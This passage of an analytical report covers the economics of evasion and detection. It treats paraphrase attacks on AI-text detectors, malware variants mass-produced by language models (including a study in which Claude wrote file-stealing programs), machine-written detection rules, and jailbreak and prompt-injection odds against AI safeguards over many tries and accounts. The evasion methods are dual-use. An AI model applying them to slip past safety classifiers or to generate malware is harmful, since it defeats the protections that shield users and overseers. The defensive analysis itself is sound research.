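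Some filters resist the search. Lowd and Meek describe one that blocks every message except two, so an attacker who knows one of the two can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying exponentially many messages. The filter is in effect an allowlist, and few people could use email with one that strict.

### Paraphrase as a mutation engine

For a long time, rewriting a whole message required a person. Language models automated this, and a paraphrasing model does for text roughly what a mutation engine did for viruses. The mutation engine guaranteed that each new copy worked, whereas a paraphrase keeps the meaning only approximately. A scanner could recover the original virus code by letting the virus decrypt itself, but a paraphrase contains no original text to recover.

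Researchers have measured how paraphrase affects detection mostly by testing tools that detect machine-written text, which teachers use to look for cheating. Machine-written essays are harder to detect than spam because their meaning doesn't show that a machine wrote them; a student could have made the same points. Most detectors therefore rely on style and word statistics, which paraphrase changes.

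Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER, with settings for how many words to change and how much to reorder. They trained it on passages from different English translations of the same foreign novels, then used it to paraphrase 300-token passages by GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The table gives the share of these passages that each of four detectors caught when set to flag 1% of human text, before and after DIPPER's strongest rewriting.

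| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% |

The model that writes the text adds the watermark by favouring words from a secret list that changes with the preceding word, and the detector counts those words. DetectGPT checks whether small edits make a passage less probable according to a language model. A fifth system, designed for another purpose, caught more passages after paraphrasing but still missed most of them. By an automatic measure, about 94% of the paraphrases were at least as close in meaning to the original as an average human paraphrase. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

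DIPPER rewrote each passage once and never tested the result. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of testing in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), using a much smaller paraphraser against a stronger detector from OpenAI. One paraphrase lowered the detection rate from 100% to about 92%. When the attacker wrote ten paraphrases, tested them all and kept the best-scoring one, the rate fell to 80%.

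### Searching everything the model has written

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which the company that runs a language model stores every output and compares suspect text with the stored outputs, ignoring style. If the closest match is close enough, the company reports that its model wrote the text. Each stored output is a signature that the company makes automatically as the model writes, so an update takes little storage and almost no time. The signature also covers many paraphrases, because they share much of the original's content.

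With 15 million stored outputs and a 1% false positive rate, the defence caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figure was 90% with one million outputs, so detection gets harder as the store grows. The defence detected under 25% of 20-token passages, and detection rates levelled off at about 50 tokens. Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing all of ChatGPT's output in 2023 would take five terabytes a month.

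The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that only the model's owner can run the search. The search also cannot cover models that people run on their own machines. The store contains private conversations, and even a "match" or "no match" answer reveals something about them.

Sadasivan and colleagues then paraphrased each passage five times in a row, which cut detection from nearly 100% to below 60%. The five rounds took about 36 seconds per passage, or two cents at an assumed hardware price of $2 an hour. Some of the passages that escaped detection may have changed in meaning. In a small study of 20 passages, human raters judged that 61% of fifth-round paraphrases kept all or most of the content.

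They also showed that the store could be used to frame innocent people. A teacher who wants to accuse a student can ask the model to paraphrase the student's essay. The company stores the paraphrase, and the search then matches the essay to it. This worked every time in their tests.

### A bound on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any detector can tell two sources of text apart. They measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random machine-written text above a random human one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

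The limit depends on the total variation distance, TV, between the two sources. For any set of texts, compare the probability that the machine writes something in the set with the probability that a person does. TV is the largest such difference over all possible sets. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. For every detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

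The proof uses the fact that the texts a detector flags form a set. The share of machine texts it catches can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, and cannot exceed 1. As the false positive rate increases from 0, this upper limit rises in a straight line from TV to 1 and then stays at 1. The area under the graph of this limit is the right-hand side of the formula.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, and a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of machine texts. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the same limit as an error rate. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, even the best detector misclassifies ½(1 − TV) of them, here 45%. Neither a better classifier nor more spending on the detector can lower that rate, because the text doesn't contain the information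 needed to do so.

Nobody knows the value of TV for real writing. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that it shrinks as models improve. They found support for this in four sizes of GPT-2, after sorting all tokens into five groups so that they could estimate the probabilities. Later evidence suggests the opposite for some models. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) report that Binoculars, a detector that compares the probabilities two language models assign to a text, had an AUROC of 1.000 on ChatGPT's text, which requires a TV of nearly 1. On text from MPT, an older model without chat training, its AUROC was 0.430, worse than guessing.

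Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound applies to a single sample, and that detectors often have more. For example, a social media account may have hundreds of posts, all written by a person or all by a machine. If the samples are independent, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples are added. The number needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², so halving the single-sample TV quadruples it.

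Suppose machines use a phrase in 55% of posts and people use it in 45%, and their posts don't otherwise differ. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of posts is then 0.1, and a detector that sees one post has an AUROC of 0.55. Counting the phrase in 100 posts from the same account raises the AUROC to about 0.92.

The reply is correct for accounts with many posts, but a teacher may have only one essay, whose sentences are not independent samples. Some detectors still do better on longer texts. Shill and Nandi found that Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of DetectGPT, caught 72% of machine-generated texts at full length and 32% when they cut the texts to 50 words.

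### Paraphrase and detectors in 2025 and 2026

A single pass of DIPPER is now a much weaker attack. Shill and Nandi tested it against nine detectors, and the AUROC of five of them rose, with Binoculars going from 0.854 to 0.935. The paraphraser leaves its own statistical marks on a text, much as Dark Avenger's engine gave scanners something to detect in any virus that used it. But when set to flag 1% of clean human writing, all nine detectors caught fewer texts after paraphrasing, and Binoculars fell from 74% to 68%. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model rewrote ChatGPT answers. Light rewriting made the answers no harder for any detector to rank above human text, and usually made them easier. Heavier rewriting moved their scores towards the middle of the range, where detectors are uncertain.

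Other changes still evade detectors. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, Binoculars caught only 30% of the texts. Cleaning cannot undo this, because nothing in the text shows which words were there before. It works better on character tricks like the "V1@gra" of older spam. One detector caught nothing after invisible characters were inserted between letters, but removing them restored 97% of the documents exactly. For look-alike letters, a table of 47 substitutions worked better than Unicode's full list of 1,861, which altered 15% of clean documents and made four detectors flag more human writing.

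Altering human text can also make these detectors flag it as machine-written. Binoculars flagged 62% of human documents that had invisible characters inserted, at a setting meant to flag 1%. The collections date from 2024, so the figures may differ for newer models.

Trained detectors lose accuracy too. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered the accuracy of nearly perfect detectors by 12 to 13 points. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), a paraphraser guided by one detector's scores lowered detection much further than plain or repeated paraphrasing. The rewritten text also evaded detectors that the attacker had not tested against.

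Companies now sell such rewriting tools as "humanizers". Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked 11 of them and found that each changed or dropped a number, a name or a quoted phrase in 35 to 65% of the documents that contained one. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, and these changes do not always make a text false. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11 to 58%. A user who needs the facts to be right has to check every rewrite, which adds to the work of producing a variant. This extra work is avoidable, since an open model that anyone can run kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in government texts.

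The tools also differed widely in how well they evaded detection. On average, seven commercial detectors gave one tool's output a 96% probability of being human and another's 13%. In a separate test on the open model's rewrites, four established detectors had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.69. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, reached 0.864 when Wang and colleagues asked it who had produced the text, but it wrongly rated 24% of the human originals as more likely to be AI than human.

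## Language models writing malware variants and detection rules, 2023 to 2026

An attacker who rewrites a malicious program can check that it still works by running it, which makes the process easy to automate. One language model writes the program, another writes tests for it, and a script runs the tests and sends any errors back to the first model.

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, built a pipeline to measure the cost of producing one more variant. They used Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 to write programs that steal files. Each program had four modules in Lua, a small scripting language: one to find the files, one to encrypt them, one to send them to a server, and an integration module to load the other three and run them in order. The researchers worked in an isolated sandbox with dummy files and a dummy server. They kept only programs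 that passed every test, the last of which checked that the files arriving at the server decrypted to exact copies of the originals.

They made 200 programs this way. The prompts for 100 of them described only what the program had to do. The prompts for the other 100 also told the model to make the program different from earlier ones and included notes on how those had worked.

### How much the programs differed

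To compare two modules, Hortea and colleagues turned each into a tree representing its grammatical structure and counted the edits needed to change one tree into the other. They divided this count by the size of the larger tree to get a distance between 0 (identical) and 1. A clustering algorithm then grouped modules that had several close neighbours and left the rest ungrouped. Security companies use similar methods to sort new files into families.

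| Module | Average distance, plain prompts | Average distance, told to differ | Ungrouped, told to differ | Rules needed to catch all 100, told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 93% | at most 2 |
| Encryption | 0.38 | 0.43 | 88% | at most 2 |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 | 2% | 1 |
| Integration | 0.09 | 0.38 | 90% | 1 |

The model varied its code a good deal even with plain prompts, where clustering left 91% of the file-finding modules ungrouped. The instruction to differ had its largest effect on the integration module, raising the ungrouped share from 0% to 90%. Among the encryption modules, 89 of 100 used the same general design with plain prompts, while every one used a different design with the instruction.

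Hortea and colleagues also compared the modules using a model that represents code by what it does. The modules generated under instructions to differ formed a single group in three of the four stages. A defender can recognise a family without telling its members apart, but the researchers treat the single group as a problem for defenders because the model cannot distinguish the variants. Recognising the family this way depends on whether harmless programs would fall into the same group, which the clustering did not test because it compared the malicious modules only with one another.

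### Why a few rules caught all of them

Hortea and colleagues then searched for ordinary signatures, sequences of up to ten consecutive words and symbols of code. They discarded sequences consisting only of Lua's keywords, operators and standard names, since any harmless script might contain those. For the sending and integration modules, at every length they tried, a single sequence matched all 100 samples, with or without the instruction to differ. The encryption modules from plain prompts were the hardest to match and needed three rules. Every complete program includes an integration module, so one rule for that module is enough to detect the program.

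Part of the modules' code stayed the same because the modules had to fit together. The integration module loaded the others by file name, such as "traversal.lua", and called functions with agreed names and arguments. The model rewrote nearly everything else inside the modules. Hortea and colleagues call the variation "wide but shallow".

The connections came from the researchers' own pipeline. Their scripts tested each module separately, so the file names and functions had to be predictable. The prompts also required status messages in a set format and a pause of a fifth of a second between files. A program can steal files without any of these features. Polygraph's signatures matched fragments that a worm's exploit needed, whereas an attacker can change a file name without breaking the program, as long as the change is consistent. A rule that matches these names detects the pipeline's output,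 much as scanners in 1992 detected Dark Avenger's engine, and it stops working when the attacker alters the pipeline.

Hortea and colleagues warn that an attacker could instead have the model write the whole program in one piece, which would remove the fixed connections. They did not test this, so the number of rules such programs would need is unknown. Defenders might still be able to match patterns that the model repeats. All 100 sending modules from plain prompts used the same encoding and the same ten-second timeout. When the model was told to make the modules differ, 92 of 100 used a different encoding, but nearly all of those used the same new one. A rule based on such a common encoding would match many harmless programs, so it would also need other features.

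The researchers also expect attackers to run a copy of a defender's model, which gives them oracle access with no limit on tests, and to keep generating programs until one gets past it.

### Break-even at 41 cents

A working program cost $0.41 with plain prompts and $0.73 with the instruction to differ from earlier programs. The second figure is higher mainly because notes on those programs made the prompts much longer. Both figures include the provider's discount for text that repeats from one call to the next. Without the discount, they are $0.44 and $1.16.

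The real costs may be somewhat higher. The breakdown covers 419 calls for the plain programs and 447 for the others, exactly the number of calls to the model that wrote the code. Another 326 and 344 calls went to the model that wrote the tests. If those cost about as much per call, a plain program cost about $0.73 and each of the others about $1.29.

The table gives the break-even coverage (the number of variants one rule must catch) at the published variant costs. The $400 price for an analyst's work is the illustrative figure from the simple model, and the $1 price for a machine-written rule is made up.

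| Cost of one rule | Variant at $0.41 | Variant at $0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 976 variants | 548 variants |
| $1 | 3 variants | 2 variants |

In the experiment, the attacker's side spent about $114 on 200 programs. One rule written by an analyst for $400 would have caught them all at $2 each, so the defender would have spent more. That result depends on where the experiment stopped. If the attacker kept using the same pipeline, the rule would keep working, and by the thousandth program the defender would have spent less. An attacker who first tested each program against the rule, however, would notice after one failure and change the file names.

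At 41 cents per variant, a language model is also expensive for a mutation engine. Repacking costs almost nothing but leaves the code inside the shell unchanged, while a language model rewrites that code. Its variants can therefore evade signatures that repacked ones cannot. Letting the program decrypt itself, defenders' longest-standing method against mutation engines, does not undo the rewriting.

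Neither figure includes the cost of building the pipeline, which an attacker pays once. The researchers also tried seven small models that run on an ordinary computer, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In 19,771 attempts at the file-finding module, only the two largest produced any working code. The largest succeeded in 126 of 2,480 attempts, or 5.1%. Its programs scored as more varied than Claude's, but many of the differences were errors, such as stray text and calls to functions that don't exist. Hortea and colleagues conclude that open models are not yet reliable enough for this work. Their test supports that conclusion only for very small models, and much larger open models exist.

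### Rewriting malware that already exists

*LLMalMorph* (2025) describes an earlier system that used an open model with human help. The researchers generated 618 variants from the source code of ten Windows malware programs, some of which spanned several files. The system has the model rewrite one function at a time, puts the new version back and compiles the program. When compilation failed, a researcher with expertise in malware fixed the errors by hand, including by correcting syntax, changing project settings and restoring code that the model had replaced with placeholders.

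The researchers submitted the variants to VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with dozens of antivirus products. Variants of one simple program were flagged by 31% fewer products on average than the original. For three more complex programs, the drop was 10 to 15%, so if 60 products had flagged the original, 51 to 54 would still have flagged the variant. About 73% of all variants had a lower detection rate than their original.

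Those reductions are modest, and some variants no longer worked. The researchers checked the evasive variants of four programs, and at least 66% of them still did what the original did. An attacker therefore has to make up to about three evasive variants for every two that work.

Human labor affects the break-even figure far more than the model's price does. If an expert who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each variant, each costs about $10. If one in three fails, a working variant costs $15, and a $400 rule breaks even after catching 27 variants, compared with 976 at $0.41 each. The two systems are not directly comparable, because Hortea and colleagues had a newer model write small programs from scratch, while *LLMalMorph* altered large existing ones in a harder language. A drop from $15 to $0.41 is plausible for small programs, but nobody has shown it for large ones.

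### What security companies have found in real attacks

Hortea and colleagues also collect reports from companies that investigate attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic described a large espionage campaign in which an AI agent did most of the work of finding targets, breaking in and taking data. The same month, Google's threat researchers documented several groups that used AI tools at various stages of an attack, along with two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. In February 2026 the antivirus company ESET reported on PromptSpy, an Android threat that uses generative AI.

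In March 2026, Bitdefender described a hacking group, APT36, that had taken up "vibeware", malware generated in bulk with AI to save development costs and avoid detection. The same month, IBM's researchers wrote about Slopoly, AI-made malware used in ransomware attacks. Gen Digital, which owns several antivirus brands, also described language models mass-producing disposable loaders, the small programs that fetch the main malware. According to Hortea and colleagues, the IBM and Gen reports show that models can produce variants different enough to escape both signatures and clustering.

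These reports are good evidence that attackers have adopted the method, but they are case studies and cannot show what share of malware comes from language models or what attackers pay for it. The companies also sell protection against the threats they describe. The evidence for bulk use is stronger than it was for the virus kits of 1992, because Bitdefender and Gen both describe attackers who were already producing malware in quantity.

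### Rules at two or three dollars each

Defenders can buy the same models to write detection rules. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of rules written by ADÉ. Their employer, the email security company Sublime Security, uses ADÉ to write rules for malicious email. Given one malicious message, ADÉ examines it, looks for similar existing rules, drafts a new rule and checks its syntax. It then runs the draft on the original message and past email, and revises it until the results are acceptable. A person reviews each rule before the company uses it.

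To compare ADÉ with human experts, the researchers hid one of the company's existing rules at a time, had ADÉ write a rule from a message that the hidden rule would have caught, and ran both rules on about 45,000 emails. They report results for 11 rules. ADÉ's rules cost between $1.51 and $5.13 each in model use, with an average of $2.55.

ADÉ's rules matched fewer emails than the human-written ones in 10 of the 11 cases. The difference was sometimes small, as with a fake Microsoft form (56 against 57). For one common fraud, in which the reply address differs from the sender's, ADÉ's rule matched 35 emails and the human-written one matched 1,558. Bertiger and colleagues attribute this to ADÉ starting from one email, while the human authors drew on a large collection.

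| | ADÉ | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails matched by the 11 rules | 740 | 3,345 |
| Harmless emails matched | 16 | 66 |
| Cost of the 11 rules | $28 | $4,400 (at an assumed $400 each) |
| Cost per malicious email | about 4 cents | $1.32 |

ADÉ's rules had lower coverage but cost far less per malicious email. In both sets, roughly 2% of matches were harmless emails. That rate would be much too high for a rule that blocks email automatically, but Sublime's rules usually pass a message on for further checks.

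The table leaves out the cost of human review. If a reviewer who earns $60 an hour spends 15 minutes on each rule, the average cost of a rule rises from $2.55 to $17.55, and the cost per malicious email becomes 26 cents. At $0.41 per variant, a rule must then cover 43 variants to break even, up from 7. The model accounts for only about 15% of that $17.55.

It is also unclear how well ADÉ's rules would work against an attacker who tries to evade them. Bertiger and colleagues scored each rule's brittleness by the kind of features it used, with penalties for exact matches on features such as addresses and hashes. ADÉ's rules and the human experts' rules scored about the same. The score is a rule of thumb, and the researchers leave testing the rules on actual variants for future work.

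### Checking rules costs more than writing them

Other systems write rules from the reports that security companies publish about attacks. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as a bottleneck, because the reports are narratives and an expert has to work out what to look for. It cites a finding that only 60 of 193 known attack patterns had a rule in Sigma, a common format for rules that search computer logs. The paper's system, AutoSigma, breaks a reported attack into steps and finds the most similar existing rule for each. One language model then adapts that rule, and a second criticises each version until it accepts one.

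A second model can catch bad syntax or a rule that misses the point of the report, but it cannot determine how often the rule would be triggered by a particular company's ordinary activity. *From IOCs to Regex* (2026) describes a system that turns details from threat reports, such as suspicious file paths, into search patterns, with false positive rates of 1.5% or lower. The researchers counted a false positive when a pattern matched the wrong item in their list of known suspicious strings, so the rates don't measure the share of harmless files or events the pattern would flag.

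*RuleAutoPilot* (2026) comes closer to that test. It generates rules for Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic, and runs them on recordings of harmless traffic. The paper points out that measures like precision cannot distinguish a rule that fires twice too often from one that fires fifty times too often, even though the second gives analysts far more work.

*AutoPYara* (Ninan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that writes YARA rules without a language model. YARA is a widely used language for describing malicious files by combinations of strings. The tool finds byte sequences that are common in a group of related files and absent from harmless software, then writes a rule that requires a certain number of them to appear together. It runs on a laptop, so the computing costs almost nothing. In its best configuration, it caught 14 percentage points more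 of the files in each group than AutoYara, the leading earlier tool.

The quality of the rules depended heavily on how the researchers grouped the files. They used about 71,000 malicious files that an antivirus company had gathered over eight years. The rules wrongly matched about 1% of harmless files when the researchers grouped the malicious files by similar bytes, but 54% when they grouped them by the family names that antivirus products assign.

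Grouping files to generate rules again involves a trade-off between coverage and false positives. Groups based on similar bytes had about four to six files on average, and groups based on family names had about 39. At $0.41 a variant, a rule that catches five files must cost no more than about $2 to match the attacker's spending. AutoPYara can manage that if nobody reviews its rules, but a false positive rate of 1% is ten times Symantec's old ceiling. Grouping by family name would give much higher coverage, but the resulting rules would block half of a customer's software. Files with no similar relatives got no rule, which in one version of the grouping excluded roughly 28,000 of the 71,000 files.

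Writing more rules makes checking harder, because small errors add up. Suppose a machine writes 1,000 rules and each wrongly matches one harmless file in 10,000, independently of the others. Together they flag about 9.5% of harmless files. If the defender tests every rule on 2,000 harmless files and drops those that match anything, about 820 rules pass, and together they still flag about 8% of other harmless files. If the defender tests on 22,000 harmless files instead, the number Ninan and colleagues had, only about 110 rules pass, and together they flag about 1%. A defender who produces rules in bulk therefore needs a large and current collection of harmless software.

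Keeping that collection current also takes work. AutoYara came with a stored list of byte patterns from ordinary software, and it often failed to write any rule for the newer files. Its earlier results had counted only the groups for which it succeeded. Its performance recovered substantially after Ninan and colleagues rebuilt the list from their own files.

### Eight million public rules

Many organisations get their YARA rules from public collections. For *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026) gathered 8.4 million rules from 1,853 code repositories on GitHub. Merging near-identical copies left about 94,400 distinct rules, with an average of 89 copies each. Ten rule authors accounted for 80% of the adoption of rules by other repositories.

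Few of these collections are kept up to date. The typical repository had gone 782 days without a change, and fewer than a third had changed in the past year. The researchers measured technical lag, the time between a rule's first appearance and its arrival in a repository that copies rules from elsewhere. The median was 1,525 days (4.2 years). People copy rules by pasting the file, so later corrections to the original do not reach the copies.

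The 4.2-year lag measures how slowly copies of rules spread through public repositories, not how long a typical antivirus customer waits for an update. Collections that security companies maintain themselves, such as the one from ReversingLabs, had a lag of zero days. One repository with more than 2.4 million rules averaged 3,021 days.

Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues also measured how long it took for the first public rule to appear after a malware family became known. They did this for 14 families, including these six:

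| Malware family | Days to first public rule |
|---|---|
| WannaCry, ransomware | 0 |
| Sunburst, a backdoor spread through a software update | 2 |
| BlackCat, ransomware | 79 |
| Emotet, which installs other malware | 1,236 |
| AgentTesla, which steals passwords | 1,476 |
| QakBot, a banking trojan that later installed other malware | 4,589 |

The effort of writing a rule cannot explain these differences. The same community wrote one for WannaCry on the day the attack became known but took more than 12 years to publish one for QakBot. The researchers conclude that public attention decides what gets covered, and that programs which quietly prepare the way for later attacks get little of it. The malware may still have been detectable during the long delays, because the study leaves out the private rules that antivirus companies ship to customers. The dates are approximate, because the researchers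 inferred them from file names and from the notes rule authors attach to changes.

A rule's presence in many collections does not show that it works. A program that checks how rules are written gave the widely shared ones an average score of 99.45 out of 100. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues then ran them on real files. One rule, which looked for a common way of encoding data as text, produced 1,337 false positives on 2,000 harmless files and was among the slow ones, at almost 46 seconds per run. Such rules persist because nobody removes them from the copies.

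A company that runs its own detection service can now have a language model write a rule for a known kind of threat for a few dollars, and can put the rule into use for all its customers at once. Finding the first sample, checking the rule against harmless files and having someone approve it are still expensive. An organisation that relies on public rule collections would still be using whatever it last copied, perhaps years ago, even though a model could write it a new rule in minutes.

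### When the models get cheaper for both sides

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how fast the price of using AI falls. The lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

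If that rate applied to malware, the $0.41 program would cost about $0.03 a year later, and the average cost of an ADÉ rule would fall from $2.55 to $0.20. The ratio between the two would change only because of costs that don't depend on AI, as the table shows for a rule against the cheaper variant.

| Defender's cost per rule | Break-even coverage now | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Model only ($2.55) | 7 variants | 7 variants |
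| Model plus a $15 review | 43 variants | 482 variants |
| Analyst ($400) | 976 variants | 12,683 variants |

Cheaper AI helps whichever side has removed more of the human work. A defender who pays for a review of every rule falls further behind each year against an attacker whose pipeline runs unattended. The advantage reverses if the defender's rules need no review and the attacker has to debug each variant by hand, as in *LLMalMorph*. If that debugging costs $10 per variant, even a free model would barely lower the attacker's costs, and the defender would steadily gain ground.

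Defenders have more reason than attackers to keep a person involved. A broken variant costs an attacker 41 cents, but a bad rule may block a program that millions of customers need, which is why Symantec's engineers inspected Hancock's signatures by eye. The defender's best chance is to have people review only the broadest rules and leave the narrow ones, which can do less damage, to software.

Roodman and Bye caution that the estimate of 13-fold a year relies on benchmark scores, which are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price trend depended on the method. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more text for each task, which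 outweighed the lower price of the text.

The two studies measure different things, and the Epoch figure seems the better guide for malware. An attacker who wants the same small Lua program next year does not need a stronger model, so he can pay the lower price. Larger programs, or programs written in one piece, may require a stronger model, in which case he may pay as much as before for a better variant. Defenders face the same choice if they want rules that cover evidence from more than one email.

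The ratio leaves out that a fall in price can free attackers from dependence on the companies that run commercial models. Those companies can watch for misuse, match prompts against their own signatures and close accounts. An attacker avoids these controls once a model that can do the same work is small enough to run on his own computer. The small models that Hortea and colleagues tested failed, which shows that this had not happened at 1.5 billion parameters. *LLMalMorph* had already done part of the work in 2025 with an open model and an expert to fix its mistakes.

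## Safeguards on AI systems against users who try many times, 2022 to 2026

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can check every request and answer. The simplest check is a keyword list, which blocks requests that contain certain words. The company can also store known attack prompts and block requests that resemble them, or train a classifier to score requests and answers. These checks supplement the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

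Safeguards on AI systems have to stop attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. Another kind of attack is prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides an instruction in an email or web page, hoping that an AI agent will follow it.

When a user rephrases a forbidden request, the new wording is a variant that stored patterns may not match. Such variants are easier to produce than variants of malware, which must still run after each change, or of spam, which must still persuade a reader. A request only has to make sense to the model, and a good model can interpret misspellings, slang and many languages. As models get better at interpreting requests, more wordings of the same request will work, and a keyword list covers only a few of them.

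The answer is harder to vary than the prompt, because a user who wants working instructions needs an answer that contains them in some form. The content of the answer therefore changes least between attempts, and recognising it takes a classifier that responds to meaning.

### Rules for prompts while a classifier retrains

Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how the technology company Cisco responds to new attacks on language models. One of its tools is the YARA rule, which antivirus analysts write for malicious files. Swanda had already applied YARA to prompts in Vigil, an open-source project that he began in 2022. Cisco handles a new attack as follows:

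1. Every night, software collects the past day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports.
2. A formula scores each item from 0 to 5, and items above a threshold go to an analyst.
3. A language model drafts a report on the attack, and the analyst corrects it.
4. If the attack has a recognisable pattern, a person writes a YARA rule for it.
5. The company runs the new rules on every prompt in its database and compares the matches with those of the old rules. It then tests the complete set of safeguards and releases the rules to customers in stages.

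The score is (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E)/3, where T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the affected models, S the credibility of the source and E how easy the attack is to carry out. An attack with T = 5, M = 4, S = 2 and E = 4 scores about 3.7. Swanda and colleagues give the technique twice the weight of the affected models because they think it is a better indicator of how urgent a threat is.

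Cisco can release a rule quickly because its effects are predictable. A new rule can change the verdict only on prompts it matches, and Cisco can check those matches in advance. A retrained classifier may start blocking requests unrelated to the new attack, so Cisco first runs it on live traffic without letting it block anything, then moves customers over gradually. This release takes days to weeks, on top of the retraining.

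Swanda and colleagues treat rules as a stopgap, suited to attacks that reuse a template, because classifiers work better against rewording. While a rule is in force, another program applies the new technique to a range of harmful requests to produce training examples for the classifier. The rule is meant to shorten the update delay, so it can be useful even if its coverage is low. Swanda and colleagues publish no response times or detection rates, so nobody outside Cisco can tell how much time the rules save or how soon attackers reword their prompts.

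### The price of a thousand tries

Suppose a safeguard misses a share q of harmful requests, and a user makes n independent tries. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Tries | Miss rate 1% | Miss rate 0.1% | Miss rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

A classifier that stops 99.9% of harmful requests will probably let at least one through if someone sends a thousand. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its most capable models. At those prices, a request and an answer of 500 tokens each cost 2.4 cents, so a thousand tries cost $24.

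If a safeguard misses 0.1% of attempts, a user who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the company closes an account after 10 blocked tries, that chance falls to 1%. A user with 1,000 fresh accounts can make 10,000 tries, which raises the chance to nearly 100%. The number of accounts limits him, because he can produce as many wordings as he likes.

Let c be the cost of a try, a the cost of an account and k the number of blocked tries before the company closes it. A request that gets through then costs him about

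(c + a/k)/q.

With c = $0.024, a = $5, k = 10 and q = 0.1%, the variant cost V in the cost model is $524, of which $500 goes on accounts. If the company never closed accounts, V would be $24. For a defender whose rules cost $400 each, closing accounts therefore lowers the number of variants a rule must cover to break even from 17 to less than one, without any improvement to the classifier.

The formula also shows that halving k raises the attacker's cost almost as much as halving the miss rate. Halving k takes no extra computing, but it affects honest users. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one block, so a company that closed accounts after a single block would lose a large share of its customers. The same user would almost never reach ten blocks by chance, but a virologist whose requests are blocked 5% of the time because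 of their subject would reach ten after about 200 requests.

A single blocked request is weak evidence of bad intent, because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, it flags about five harmless requests for every attack it catches. A company can review the whole conversation before closing an account, but that takes time and may require a human reviewer.

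Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a day, slow down attackers just as they slow down spammers who test messages. Rate limits and account closures both fail against someone who can get accounts cheaply, and neither applies to a model that people run on their own computers.

### Why misses cluster

The formula assumes that every try has the same independent chance of getting through. Companies have published enough results on prompt injection to check this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model, and VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. The last column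 gives the formula's prediction from the success rate of a single try.

| Model | One try | Number of tries | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
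| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

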